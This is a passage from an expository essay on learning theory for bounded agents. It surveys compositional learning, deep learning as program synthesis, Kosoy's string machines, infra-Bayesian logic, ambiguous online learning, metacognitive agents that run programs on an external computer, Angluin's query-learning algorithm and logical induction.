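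The learner avoids this with boosting. It trains a series of rough models, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote. The number of models has to grow only like the logarithm of the required accuracy. Labelling every step in the blocks used for training takes about d·τ labels, and finding the earlier models' mistakes takes about d·T/τ more, for a total of

d·(τ + T/τ),

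up to logarithmic factors. The best choice is τ = √T. For a million steps, the total is about 2,000·d labels instead of 1,000,000·d.

The full algorithm, AutoLearn, keeps dividing the blocks into smaller ones until each block is a single step. With T = 65,536, it uses four levels and divides each block into 16. In general, the number of labels is d times 2^(√log T), up to extra factors in the exponent, and grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. Because of those extra factors, AutoLearn may need fewer labels than the simple version only for very long sequences.

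This reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to compute them. Rajaraman and colleagues justify counting each state as one unit by pointing out that, for tasks such as modular arithmetic, many processors working in parallel can find a distant state quickly.

In the second result, the learner has no labels, only a checker that tests whether a proposed state is correct. The learner starts with a model that can sometimes solve short blocks. If the model gets each of 20 blocks right half the time, it solves the whole sequence about once in a million attempts. If the learner can check the state at the end of each block before going on, it needs only about 40 guesses on average. It can then train on the results, so the starting model has to be competent only on short blocks.

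AutoLearn also needs fewer labels for shorter regular expressions, which is close to a preference for simplicity. The number of labels it needs grows only in proportion to the expression's length k, even though the automaton can have about 2^k states. This is partly because each label gives a lot of information, listing every position in the expression that the word so far could have reached.

The theorems cover only deterministic rules in which the current state contains everything relevant about the past. They also assume a fast method for finding a rule that fits any set of single steps, so a cipher hidden inside one step would still be unlearnable. Above all, the learner is told in advance what a state is and that the task consists of repeated steps, whereas deep learning usually has to discover this.

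### Deep learning as program synthesis

Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that networks discover such structure. Furman uses "program synthesis" to mean a search for a program that fits the data, with a preference for simple programs. Solomonoff induction is the ideal version of this search, and deep learning would be a feasible one. A program here is again a combination of simple pieces that each have few inputs.

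The most direct evidence comes from researchers who have worked out what trained networks compute. In one experiment, a small transformer learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of all pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly from chance to nearly perfect, as a new algorithm formed in its weights. The network placed the numbers around a circle and added two of them by adding their angles. To score a possible answer c to a + b, it used cosines of multiples of

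2π(a + b − c)/113,

which all equal 1 when c is correct and tend to cancel otherwise.

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, is a more realistic example. Its dog-head detector combines detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many detectors share the same edge detectors, much as programs share subroutines. Furman also gives indirect evidence, such as that networks with different designs tend to develop similar internal representations.

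Clean examples like these are rare. Furman replies that the tools for studying networks may measure them at the wrong level, just as the voltages of single transistors reveal little about the game a chip is running. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

Furman names two unsolved problems. First, programs are discrete, but a network's weights can change smoothly from one program to another, so it is unclear where one program ends and the next begins. Second, it is unclear how gradient descent could find good programs when every known approximation of Solomonoff induction takes exponential time. Furman tentatively suggests that simple programs lie along downhill paths to more complex ones, so that training can build up a program piece by piece, roughly as it does with staircase functions.

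The most important objection in the comments is that gradient descent fails to find some very short programs. One reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to classify k simple images and output the parity of the answers. Training stopped working at around k = 4, but adding the individual classifications as targets made it work up to about k = 20. Furman agreed that a substantial gap separates Bayesian learning from gradient descent, and gave pseudorandom functions as another example. Any preference for simple programs is therefore limited to those that gradient descent can reach, and nobody has yet characterised that set.

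Another reader objected that a network with its weights is already a program in the usual sense of algorithmic information theory, so the contrast between networks and programs is confusing. Furman's essay already addresses part of this objection by comparing a network's architecture to a programmable chip and making its claim about the circuit that training configures on the chip. But without a definition of that circuit, it is hard to say what would count as a network that had not learned a program.

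### Kosoy's view

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as transformers, already learn under the frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of which functions networks favour and how well they generalise would be another way to identify this prior. The random hierarchy model is a small step towards such a theory because it predicts how much data a network needs. No comparable result exists for most functions that networks learn in practice, and a theory of prediction would still not resolve the planning requirement.

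Kosoy nevertheless does not treat deep learning theory as a priority. Many academic researchers already work on it, so additional effort is less valuable there than in neglected areas. A major breakthrough could also make AI systems much more capable, even if nobody had learned to align them. Kosoy acknowledges that the risk of advancing capabilities may apply to other parts of the agenda too. She thinks alignment researchers could reasonably work on deep learning theory if they are especially well placed to do so and disciplined enough to withhold dangerous results.

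## Languages for building large environments from small parts

Another way to get a frugal universal prior is to design a language for hypotheses directly. AIXI's language is the set of all computer programs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that a bounded agent needs a weaker language, in which it describes a large environment by joining small parts with a fixed set of operations.

A time limit on programs doesn't limit the computation needed to plan with them, since even a very fast program, like the one for the satisfiability game, can be hard to plan with. In the language Kosoy has in mind, each way of joining parts would add only a limited amount to the computation needed for planning, so a hypothesis with a short description would take little computation to plan with. Real environments may suit such a language because they often consist of separate places, or of processes that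 run on different scales of space and time.

### A short rule with a huge automaton

A good choice of language can shorten a description exponentially. One example is the rule that the n-th symbol from the end of a string of a's and b's must be an a. A regular expression for this rule needs only about n parts: any number of symbols, then an a, then any n − 1 symbols. The smallest deterministic automaton for the same rule stores the last n symbols, which takes 2ⁿ states.

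Fewer states are not enough, because the automaton has to be in a different state after each string of length n. For n = 3, compare aab with abb, which differ in the second place. Adding a b to each gives aabb and abbb, whose third symbols from the end are a and b, so the automaton has to accept one and reject the other. It could not do this if aab and abb had left it in the same state. In general, if two strings differ in the i-th place, the automaton has to accept one and reject the other after the same i − 1 symbols are added to both. For n = 40, the automaton has about a trillion states.

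### Independent parts and nested time scales

The simplest candidate in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is a language called compositional polytope-MDPs, which has two operations. One combines non-interacting environments in parallel, and these need not change in step with each other. Suppose a workshop has ten machines, each with ten possible states and its own controls. If no machine affects another and total earnings are the sum of each machine's earnings, the owner can plan for each machine separately, using ten tables of ten states instead of one table of ten billion.

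The other operation arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. For example, a courier might have a slow plan for choosing the next town and a fast plan for walking to the station. The courier wants to reach the station only because the slow plan requires it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that this operation gives a natural definition of instrumental values, the things an agent wants for the sake of something else.

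According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a planner can find the optimal policy for any environment in this language in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description. This satisfies Kosoy's planning requirement, and the prior can easily give shorter descriptions more weight.

The language's main weakness is its limited richness, since the parts of most real environments interact. Even mild interaction can make planning hard. For example, the workshop's machines might share one mechanic, who can attend to only one machine per round while the others keep wearing out. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that planning in problems of this kind is PSPACE-hard. An infra-Bayesian version of the language, which Kosoy lists as future work, might help a little, because a credal set could account for weak influences between parts.

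The learning requirement was also unproved in 2023. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for regret bounds first for learners with unlimited computing time, then for efficient ones. It also proposes adding more operations and finding a way to include how states and actions appear to the agent.

### String machines

Kosoy's second candidate, string machines, is much more expressive. The name comes from string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes joined by wires. Each wire carries a piece of data, and each box turns the data on its incoming wires into data on its outgoing wires. Joining two diagrams end to end or placing them side by side gives another diagram. String diagrams come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose.

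Each box in a string machine is a transducer, a machine that reads an input one symbol at a time and writes an output. An automaton is a transducer whose only output is its final state. Ordinary transducers can add symbols only to the end of their output. Kosoy's transducers store one or more strings and can rebuild them after reading each symbol, so they can also add symbols to the beginning. Their inputs can be trees or graphs as well as strings, which allows them to process computer programs.

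Two boxes are enough for the rule "the n-th symbol from the end is a":

1. The first box reverses the input by putting each new symbol at the front of its stored string. When it reads abb, it stores a, then ba, then bba. It needs only one state.
2. The second box reads the reversed string and checks whether its n-th symbol is an a. It needs n states for counting, one for "accept" and one for "reject".

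For n = 40, these boxes have 43 states between them, while the single automaton has a trillion. But the string machine is slower, because it has to start again whenever the string gets longer, while the automaton takes one step per new symbol.

Several boxes can also check a long rule together, each handling one part. Kosoy's example is a sequence that should repeat with period n. In a chain of n automata, each automaton checks one position in the period and passes the sequence on if the symbols there are all equal. For a sequence of bits with n = 40, each automaton needs about 120 states, so the chain needs about 4,800. A single automaton would have to store the first 40 bits, which takes more than a trillion states. Kosoy suspects that every regular expression for this rule is exponentially long too.

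### Limits on growth

Without further restrictions, string machines can produce enormous outputs. For example, a transducer might replace its stored string with two copies whenever it reads a symbol. After reading thirty symbols, it would have turned a stored string of length one into a string of about a billion symbols.

Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, prevent this with what they call filtered transducers. They give each piece of data a size, called its degree, and each stored string a budget of the form

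a·x + b,

where a and b are fixed whole numbers and x is a placeholder for size. When the transducer reads an input of size ℓ, the budget for what it may now store rises to a·(x + ℓ) + b. With a = 2, for example, it can add two symbols for every symbol it reads. But every time it doubles a stored string, the result needs a budget with twice the a. A transducer with finitely many states has a largest budget, so it can double the string only a fixed number of times.

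A transducer may also have auxiliary inputs, which it can copy into its output but does not read. If it has finitely many output states and every input budget has an a of at least 1, then the size of its output is at most

A · (size of the input it reads) + B · (size of its largest auxiliary input) + C,

where A, B and C depend only on the transducer. It follows that the total amount of data the boxes in a given diagram have to read grows only linearly with the size of the diagram's inputs. If each box takes time proportional to what it reads, the whole machine runs in linear time.

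The constant can still be huge for a long chain, since thirty boxes that each double their input produce a billion symbols from one. Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore give conditions under which the total stays polynomial in the number of boxes, N. Each box may multiply sizes by at most a fixed factor, the fixed amounts that boxes add may grow only polynomially in N, and only about log N boxes may multiply sizes at all. With 1,024 boxes, ten doublings multiply the size by 1,024, whereas doubling in every box would multiply it by about 10³⁰⁸.

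These theorems bound the time needed to run a string machine based on how its parts combine, as Kosoy wanted. But planning can still be hard, even when every box is small and none enlarges its input. For example, suppose a chain has one box for each clause of a Boolean formula, and each box reads a list of truth values and passes it on only if the values make its clause true. If an agent writes the list and earns a reward when the list gets through the whole chain, planning amounts to solving satisfiability. String machines therefore fail the planning requirement unless P = NP or some further restriction excludes chains like this one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions that there are natural ways to limit the language's expressiveness and leaves planning and learning algorithms for future research.

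Learning is no easier, since the language includes all small automata, to which Kearns and Valiant's hardness result applies. That result does not cover learners that can ask questions, so string machines may be better suited to agents that can run programs.

### Machines that build machines

Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that the string machines described so far, if all their boxes have finitely many states, recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. They sketch a proof, and results about Rajeev Alur and Pavol Černý's streaming string transducers support the conjecture. These transducers also store strings and restrict copying, and chains of them recognise only regular languages. If the conjecture is true, these string machines can describe only what finite automata can, but their descriptions can be exponentially shorter.

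A special box called the meta-vertex adds power by receiving a string machine as data and running it. Cataltepe and Kosoy use it to recognise palindromes, which no finite automaton can do for strings of every length. For each symbol of the input, a transducer adds a tester to the front of a chain, so the tester for the last symbol comes first. The tester for a, for instance, removes the first symbol of its input if it is an a, and otherwise outputs a rejection mark. The meta-vertex then feeds the original string into the chain. On abba, the testers successively leave bba, ba, a and nothing, so the machine accepts. On abb, the first tester is for b but the string starts with a, so the machine rejects.

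Cataltepe and Kosoy guess that machines with a limited number of levels of meta-vertices recognise only context-free languages, which fairly simple grammars can generate. An example is the set of correctly nested bracket sequences. A small change to the palindrome machine seems to refute this guess. The input is now two strings separated by a marker, and the machine builds a chain of testers for the symbols before the marker, this time in their original order. If the meta-vertex feeds the second string into this chain, nothing remains if and only if the two strings are equal. The set of inputs whose two strings are equal is a standard example of a language that is not context-free.

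Kosoy sketches how string machines with unlimited levels could simulate any Turing machine, which would give the language all the problems of ordinary programs. Limiting the levels ensures that every machine stops, but not that it stops soon. For instance, a small machine could build a chain with one doubling box per input symbol and then run it, producing 2ⁿ symbols from an input of length n. The length of a machine's description therefore no longer bounds its running time. Cataltepe and Kosoy suggest including a bound on output growth in the measure of description length, but they have not worked out how to do this for several levels.

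Their theorems are also limited to deterministic machines. Most environments involve chance, and Kosoy's probabilistic string machines still lack similar guarantees.

Other category theorists are developing compositional descriptions of learning systems. *Compositional Optimization* (Barth, 2025) presents a preliminary framework, developed with David Spivak, for composing certain classes of optimising systems. The framework is meant to connect the categorical theory of dynamical systems with multi-agent reinforcement learning and information theory. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) describes gradient-based learning and a form of classical mechanics in the same compositional language, whose components have inputs, outputs and adjustable parameters. This work could supply useful operations for joining parts, but a frugal language would also need bounds on the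 resources those operations use.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

A few general statements can describe a large world. In the room with a hundred switches, for example, a single statement can specify that each action flips its own switch and leaves the others alone. Ordinary logic can express this but is less suited to partial knowledge about probabilities. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is wet" corresponds to the set of things for which it is true. Infra-Bayesian logic replaces these sets with infradistributions, which generalise credal sets.

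In a simplified version, every statement stands for a credal set. "And" keeps the distributions in both sets, while "or" combines the two sets and adds all mixtures of their members. If the chance of a wet season is between 30% and 80% under one statement and at least 60% under another, "and" gives 60% to 80%. One statement implies another if its credal set lies inside the other's.

In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". This doesn't always hold here, because "B or C" also includes mixtures of B and C. Suppose A is "the chance is exactly 50%", B is "the chance is at most 30%" and C is "the chance is at least 80%". With mixtures, "B or C" covers every chance from 0 to 100%, so "A and (B or C)" is the same as A. But "(A and B) or (A and C)" is a contradiction, because A is incompatible with both B and C.

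A description of an environment consists of a symbol for the starting state, a symbol for each action, and axioms about these symbols. Each action symbol relates a state to the possible distributions of the next state. Every interpretation that satisfies the axioms is a POMDP with credal sets in place of exact transition probabilities. A prior could favour short lists of axioms, much as the Solomonoff prior favours short programs. Kosoy would let the axioms define abbreviations, because writing out every repeated term can make a description exponentially longer.

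The full language, in which predicates can apply to other predicates, is not yet fully defined. Its semantics requires every operation to be continuous, but Kosoy found that "and" and "for all" are not continuous on infinite spaces. Kosoy thinks this can probably be fixed. A simpler first-order version is fully defined, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it less natural for describing environments.

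Even with a complete definition, the full language could be very hard to use. Kosoy's best guess is that a computer could eventually confirm that a conclusion does not follow from given axioms, but might search forever if the conclusion does follow. The version without quantifiers looks more promising. Kosoy conjectures that when credal sets are defined only by linear equations, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a list of statements is consistent. The same problem is NP-hard in ordinary logic.

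The evidence for the conjecture comes from a related logic in which statements are subspaces, such as lines and planes through the origin. Here "and" takes the intersection of two subspaces, and "or" takes the smallest subspace that contains both. Their dimensions always satisfy

dim(a and b) + dim(a or b) = dim(a) + dim(b).

Kosoy's proposed algorithm represents the fraction of the whole space's dimension that each statement takes up as an unknown number between 0 and 1. It uses a linear programme to look for numbers that satisfy all the equations and inequalities. Every consistent list of statements has such a solution, but Kosoy has only a partial argument that every solution comes from a consistent list.

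This problem may be easier than satisfiability because statements don't have to be either true or false. For example, if a and b are two different lines through the origin of a plane, "a and b" is a contradiction because the lines meet only at the origin, and "a or b" is certain because together they span the plane. In ordinary logic, one of the statements would have to be true and the other false, and satisfiability is hard because it requires making many such choices at once. Here both statements have the value ½. This flexibility also limits what the logic can express. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, no short list of axioms can force a large set of statements to behave like ordinary true-or-false variables.

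Infra-Bayesian logic therefore suits the preference for simple hypotheses and could be very rich, but it has no planning or learning algorithm yet. Even the conjectured algorithm would determine only whether an agent's axioms are consistent, not what the agent should do.

### Partial models that allow several labels

An agent that learns a large environment one part at a time has an incomplete model until it has learned every part. Infra-Bayesian agents can use incomplete models, but they prepare for the worst case, so how they treat the gaps depends on their rewards. Kosoy thought that building a model in steps should depend less on rewards. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) therefore studies incomplete models in a setting with no rewards or actions.

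In each round, the learner sees a situation x and predicts a set of labels α, and then sees the actual label y. The true hypothesis h* gives a set of possible labels for each situation. A prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x),

which means that α includes the actual label and contains nothing that the true hypothesis rules out.

One of Kosoy's examples is a car. The laws of physics limit how its speed can change, but they do not determine what the driver will do. Suppose the car's next speed can be 9, 10 or 11. If the learner predicts 10 or 11 and the driver slows to 9, the learner was overconfident. If it predicts anything from 9 to 12, it was underconfident, because 12 is impossible. The learner notices overconfidence immediately, but no single observation reveals that it was underconfident.

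In classical online learning, if one of the hypotheses is true, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that in ambiguous learning, the best achievable number of mistakes is bounded by a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, depending on the hypothesis class.

A simple class shows where √N comes from. Under each hypothesis, both labels, 0 and 1, are possible in every situation except one, where only 1 is possible. Suppose an opponent shows the learner up to 100 situations, each up to 100 times, always with the label 1 as long as the learner predicts "0 or 1". If the learner never changes its prediction for some situation, that situation may be the exceptional one, in which case the learner has been underconfident 100 times. If the learner predicts only 1, the opponent answers 0 and moves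 on to the next situation. Either way, the opponent can force 100 mistakes in at most 10,000 rounds. The learner can keep the total below about 200 by predicting "0 or 1" until it has seen a situation 100 times with no 0, and only then predicting 1.

For a finite class with |H| hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm that makes at most about √(N·log|H|) mistakes, times a factor no larger than the number of labels. It resembles exponential weights, but it raises the weight of a hypothesis whenever the algorithm's prediction would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true. It has to track every hypothesis, so it does not solve the problem of computing time. The theory assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, that hypotheses involve no probabilities, and that the number of labels is finite.

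Kosoy reports that the complexity measure behind these bounds behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts, but that attempts to turn this into computationally efficient compositional learning algorithms "haven't produced much so far". Rajaraman and colleagues proved that splitting up a task can greatly reduce the data needed, but they told the learner in advance how the task divides. Kosoy now thinks it is more natural to study an easier problem, in which hypotheses still allow several labels but the learner predicts only one. Kosoy is also more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning.

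## Agents that run programs on an external computer

The agents considered so far learn only from their environment. Kosoy's metacognitive agents can also experiment with computations by sending programs to an external computer, called the envelope, and receiving the outputs. This channel is separate from the agent's ordinary actions and observations. The envelope does the heavy calculations, so the agent's own learning algorithm, called the core, can stay fairly simple and fast.

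Kosoy originally called this framework Turing reinforcement learning, but dropped the name because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps. It consists mostly of definitions and sketches. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the framework seems increasingly important but that "an in-depth analysis is still pending".

### Beliefs about computations

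Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what a known program will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

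A metacognitive agent avoids this by considering imaginary worlds in which programs have different outputs from their real ones. Let Γ be the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs, perhaps subject to some weak consistency conditions. Only one member of Γ is correct, but the agent has a probability distribution or a credal set over Γ. For example, if programs P and Q each output one bit, there are four possible assignments. An agent that has learned that P and Q agree is left with two. The consistency conditions have to be weak because full logical consistency would leave only the correct assignment, which no computer can work out for all programs.

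The agent can combine these beliefs with beliefs about the world. Suppose a reward of 1 is behind the left door if P outputs 1 and behind the right door if P outputs 0. If the agent assigns 70% probability to P outputting 1, it can open the left door for an expected reward of 0.7, or run P first to be certain which door has the reward. It can also learn about P without running it, because finding the reward behind the left door implies that P outputs 1.

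Hypotheses of this type can be far richer than those of an ordinary agent. "The world behaves as program P describes" is a short statement, and the agent can consider it even if P would take a million years to run. Kosoy suggests putting all the agent's beliefs about the world "inside quotation" in this way. Even a hypothesis that the Solomonoff prior generated the world is simple to state. If the world is computable, one of these hypotheses describes it exactly. Nonrealizability is then a problem only for the outputs of programs, for which the agent still needs partial descriptions.

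### A slow program and a fast one

One of Kosoy's examples shows how an agent could use its spare time. A short but slow program P₁ describes the world, and a long but fast program P₂ always gives the same outputs as P₁.

Suppose the agent plays a board game with one second per move, and its opponent always makes the move that P₁ selects. P₁ is short because it simply searches through all continuations, but it takes a minute per move. P₂ takes a tenth of a second, but it is long because it contains a great many rules about particular positions. The agent can consider three hypotheses:

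- H₁ is "the opponent plays like P₁". It is simple, so the agent can learn it from a few games, but P₁ is too slow to use during play.
- H₂ is "the opponent plays like P₂". It is fast enough to use, but so complex that the agent would need a huge number of games to learn it directly.
- M is "P₁ and P₂ always agree". It is also complex, but it is a purely mathematical claim. Between games, the agent can test it by running both programs on the same positions.

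H₁ and M together are as useful as H₂. As a rough illustration, suppose P₁ is 100 bits long, P₂ is 10,000 bits long, and learning takes one sample per bit. Learning H₂ directly would take 10,000 observed moves. With the envelope, the agent needs only 100 observed moves and about 10,000 runs of each program, which take roughly a week.

Kosoy would like a guarantee with separate sample requirements for mathematics and physics. For any mathematical hypothesis M and physical hypothesis H, the agent should learn to exploit their combination once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M and enough physical samples for the complexity of H. Kosoy thinks it plausible that this can be made rigorous, but has not stated it as a theorem. The guarantee would probably need an exception for passwords and seeds, like the one in Kosoy's epistemic regret bound. For example, P₂ might be fast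 only because it contains the secret key of a cipher, and no realistic amount of spare time would be enough to find that key.

### Metacognitive regret

Regret compares an agent with a rival that knows the true hypothesis, so a designer has to decide how much this rival knows about computations. Suppose the agent faces two new doors every day, and a new program determines which one hides a reward of 1. Running the program reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent knows this rule but initially doesn't know what any of the programs will output.

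| Rival | Guaranteed reward per day |
|---|---|
| Cannot use the envelope | 0.5, by choosing a door at random |
| Can use the envelope, but has to run programs to learn their outputs | 0.9 |
| Knows all outputs in advance | 1 |

Competing with the first rival is too easy, since an agent that flips a coin every day and never runs a program has no regret. The third rival is too strong, since even an agent that runs every program loses 0.1 per day relative to it forever, and the loss is 0.5 per day if the programs are too long to run. Kosoy notes that requiring low regret against such a rival leads to agents like AIXI. Metacognitive regret uses the second rival, which makes the guarantee stronger than the ordinary infra-Bayesian one, but it may still be feasible.

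Formally, a hypothesis assigns to each policy a credal set over pairs, each consisting of a member of Γ and a history of actions and observations. Dropping Γ and the envelope's part of the history gives the first benchmark, and conditioning on the true member of Γ gives the third. Low metacognitive regret is not equivalent to low regret on either benchmark.

### A two-level approach to traps

When traps are possible, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if every hypothesis is a small deterministic MDP. Kosoy sketches a solution that divides the task into two levels. The agent must be able to use its prior over environments, ζ, to compute quickly how likely each observation is after any history, even if it can't plan with ζ. This is easy for a prior over a few hundred small MDPs, because the agent only has to update a few hundred weights.

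1. In metalearning, the agent treats this calculation as a program and looks for a simpler, possibly incomplete description of its outputs, called a metahypothesis. It can simulate disastrous actions without suffering the consequences, so it does not have to balance exploration against reward.
2. In metacontrol, the agent uses the metahypothesis to choose actions in the real world. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the usual balance between exploration and reward, but within the limits that the metahypothesis identifies as safe.

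For example, ζ might contain 200 hypotheses about a mountain. They place the cliffs in different spots, but never on a marked path. The agent could simulate many walks and find the metahypothesis that no step along a marked path is fatal, which leaves everything else unspecified. It could then explore the real paths freely and find out which one leads to the village.

In the simplest version, each metahypothesis is a small regular decision process with credal sets. Kosoy thinks an efficient metalearning algorithm probably exists under suitable assumptions, but gives no proof. The agent would also repeat the metalearning as it gains experience, using its current beliefs in place of the original prior. Kosoy calls the resulting guarantee opportunistic because the agent can take advantage of a useful simplification whenever its beliefs allow one.

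This scheme doesn't remove the NP-hardness. It replaces the Bayes-optimal policy with the best policy for a coarser description, which may be much worse.

The approach also assumes that running programs does no lasting harm. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this a reasonable approximation for most programs. If it holds, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. But some programs exploit flaws in hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. Kosoy suggests that the agent could slightly randomise the code it runs, which would make it less likely to run a harmful program by accident. Kosoy expects that some such guarantee is possible, but has not proved one. Until then, the approach depends on this assumption, which matters because an agent that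 searches through huge numbers of programs is more likely than a human programmer to come across a dangerous one.

### Learning how to learn

Since learning is a computation, an agent that learns about computations could improve its own learning. Kosoy calls one version of this recursive metalearning. The designer associates each hypothesis Θ with a prior ζ_Θ over refinements of Θ, more specific hypotheses to consider once the agent has learned Θ. For example, Θ might be the hypothesis that the outputs of a long series of programs repeat with a period of at most ten. There are at most 2,046 such patterns of bits, so an agent that has learned Θ should choose among these instead of returning to a general prior over all sequences.

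An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a good enough regret bound for its hypothesis class, given some measure of each hypothesis's complexity.
2. For every Θ in the class, the class also contains the metahypothesis "ζ_Θ is right", and this metahypothesis is not much more complex than Θ. For example, its complexity might be at most a polynomial in that of Θ.

The metahypothesis has to refer to a program that represents ζ_Θ, but the agent may be uncertain about what that program outputs. This makes a belief about program outputs depend on program outputs. Kosoy handles this circularity with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that at least one distribution over Γ is consistent with such a belief. The set of all consistent distributions is closed and convex, so it is a credal set that the agent can use as a hypothesis.

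This part is a proved construction, but the definition as a whole is still a sketch. Kosoy does not specify how good the regret bound must be, or give an agent that satisfies the definition.

Recursive metalearning would be most useful if mathematics always contained more structure to discover. There are always new facts to learn, because no algorithm can predict the output of every program, but an agent could learn some of them just by memorising outputs one at a time. Kosoy conjectures that every true hypothesis has a true refinement that the agent could not obtain by adding finitely many observations to the original hypothesis. Kosoy considers this very probable, at least for natural classes such as tree automata, but has not proved it.

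### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A metacognitive agent still needs a class of hypotheses about computations that it can feasibly learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests automata that read trees and, more generally, string machines. Even ordinary automata are hard to learn from random examples if RSA is secure. But an agent with an envelope can choose which programs to run, and Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave an efficient algorithm for learners that can ask two kinds of question about an unknown automaton:

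- In a membership query, the learner chooses a string and finds out whether the automaton accepts it.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton. A teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, which is a string that only one of the two automata accepts.

Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain why both kinds of query are useful. A learner that uses only membership queries can never be sure it has found the right automaton, because infinitely many automata that accept different sets of strings fit any finite list of answers. Equivalence queries alone are enough in principle, but the learner might have to propose every possible automaton in turn.

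The learner keeps one string for each state it has found, starting with the empty string for the initial state. It also keeps a list of endings for telling states apart. If two strings get different answers when the learner adds the same ending to both, they must lead to different states. To find out where a letter leads from a known state, the learner adds the letter to that state's string and looks for a stored string that gets the same answers with every ending on the list. If there is none, it has found a new state. Once it knows where every letter leads from every state it has found, it proposes the resulting automaton.

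The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through the example of an automaton that accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

1. The learner starts with one state and one ending, the empty string. The automaton rejects the empty string, a and b, so the learner cannot tell them apart. It proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything, and the teacher gives the counterexample bbb.
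2. In the proposed automaton, b leads back to the initial state, so removing the first b from bbb should make no difference. But the real automaton accepts bbb and rejects bb. The string b therefore leads to a new state, and the ending bb distinguishes it from the initial one.
3. With these two endings, bb gives the same answers as the empty string. The learner proposes an automaton with two states, which also rejects everything, and the teacher gives bbb again. This time the learner finds that bb and the empty string give different answers when it adds b. So bb leads to a third state, and b becomes a new ending.
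4. The string bbb gives different answers from all three known strings, so it leads to a fourth state. Adding another letter never gives a new state, and the learner's next proposal is correct.

| String for the state | Accepted as it is? | Accepted with b added? | Accepted with bb added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | No |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| bb | No | Yes | No |
| bbb | Yes | No | No |

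If the smallest correct automaton has m states, the alphabet has k letters, and no counterexample is longer than n, the learner needs at most m equivalence queries and about

m²(1 + k) + m·log₂ n

membership queries. For 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, this comes to 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries, although there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible transition tables.

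Suppose an agent suspects that an automaton can predict from the text of certain programs whether they output 1. It can make a membership query by running one of these programs. It has no teacher to answer equivalence queries, but Kosoy describes two substitutes. If the agent cares about programs from a known distribution, it can test its hypothesis on a random sample. If the hypothesis is wrong about at least 1% of programs, a sample of 1,000 will reveal an error with a probability of more than 99.99%. If the agent instead has to predict one output after another, it can use its current hypothesis until it makes a mistake, then use that mistake as a counterexample. If the automaton has 100 states, the agent will make at most 99 mistakes, however many predictions it has to make.

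Making few prediction mistakes does not ensure a high reward. For example, a small automaton can recognise an n-bit password. A learner that expects every attempt to fail will be right until somebody happens to type the password, so it can predict almost perfectly without ever unlocking the terminal.

Kosoy would like to use the same approach for planning. The agent would form a hypothesis about computations that simplifies its prior enough to make planning feasible. If the resulting policy did worse under the true prior than expected under the hypothesis, the agent might extract a counterexample from the failure. The agent would need an efficient way to sample from the prior, and whether the approach can work is an open question.

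Another open question is how to learn string machines. The number of queries in Angluin's algorithm grows with the number of states, but ideally it would depend on the length of the description as a string machine, which can be exponentially smaller.

Metacognitive agents therefore still require a search for a frugal universal prior. Their prior over the world can be very rich and favour short programs, but planning and learning then depend on a second prior, over computations, which must be feasible to learn from. This second prior may be easier to find, because the agent can choose its own experiments and most of them are harmless.

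### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different solution to uncertainty about mathematics. Their theorems are much stronger, but their theory doesn't describe an agent. They interpret probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. A logical inductor is a computable method of setting prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

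Suppose no fast algorithm can predict late digits of π better than chance. If the market kept pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 15 cents for successive values of n, a trader could sell one share for each n. The trader would have to pay $1 on about one share in ten, leaving an average profit of 5 cents per share, so the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents.

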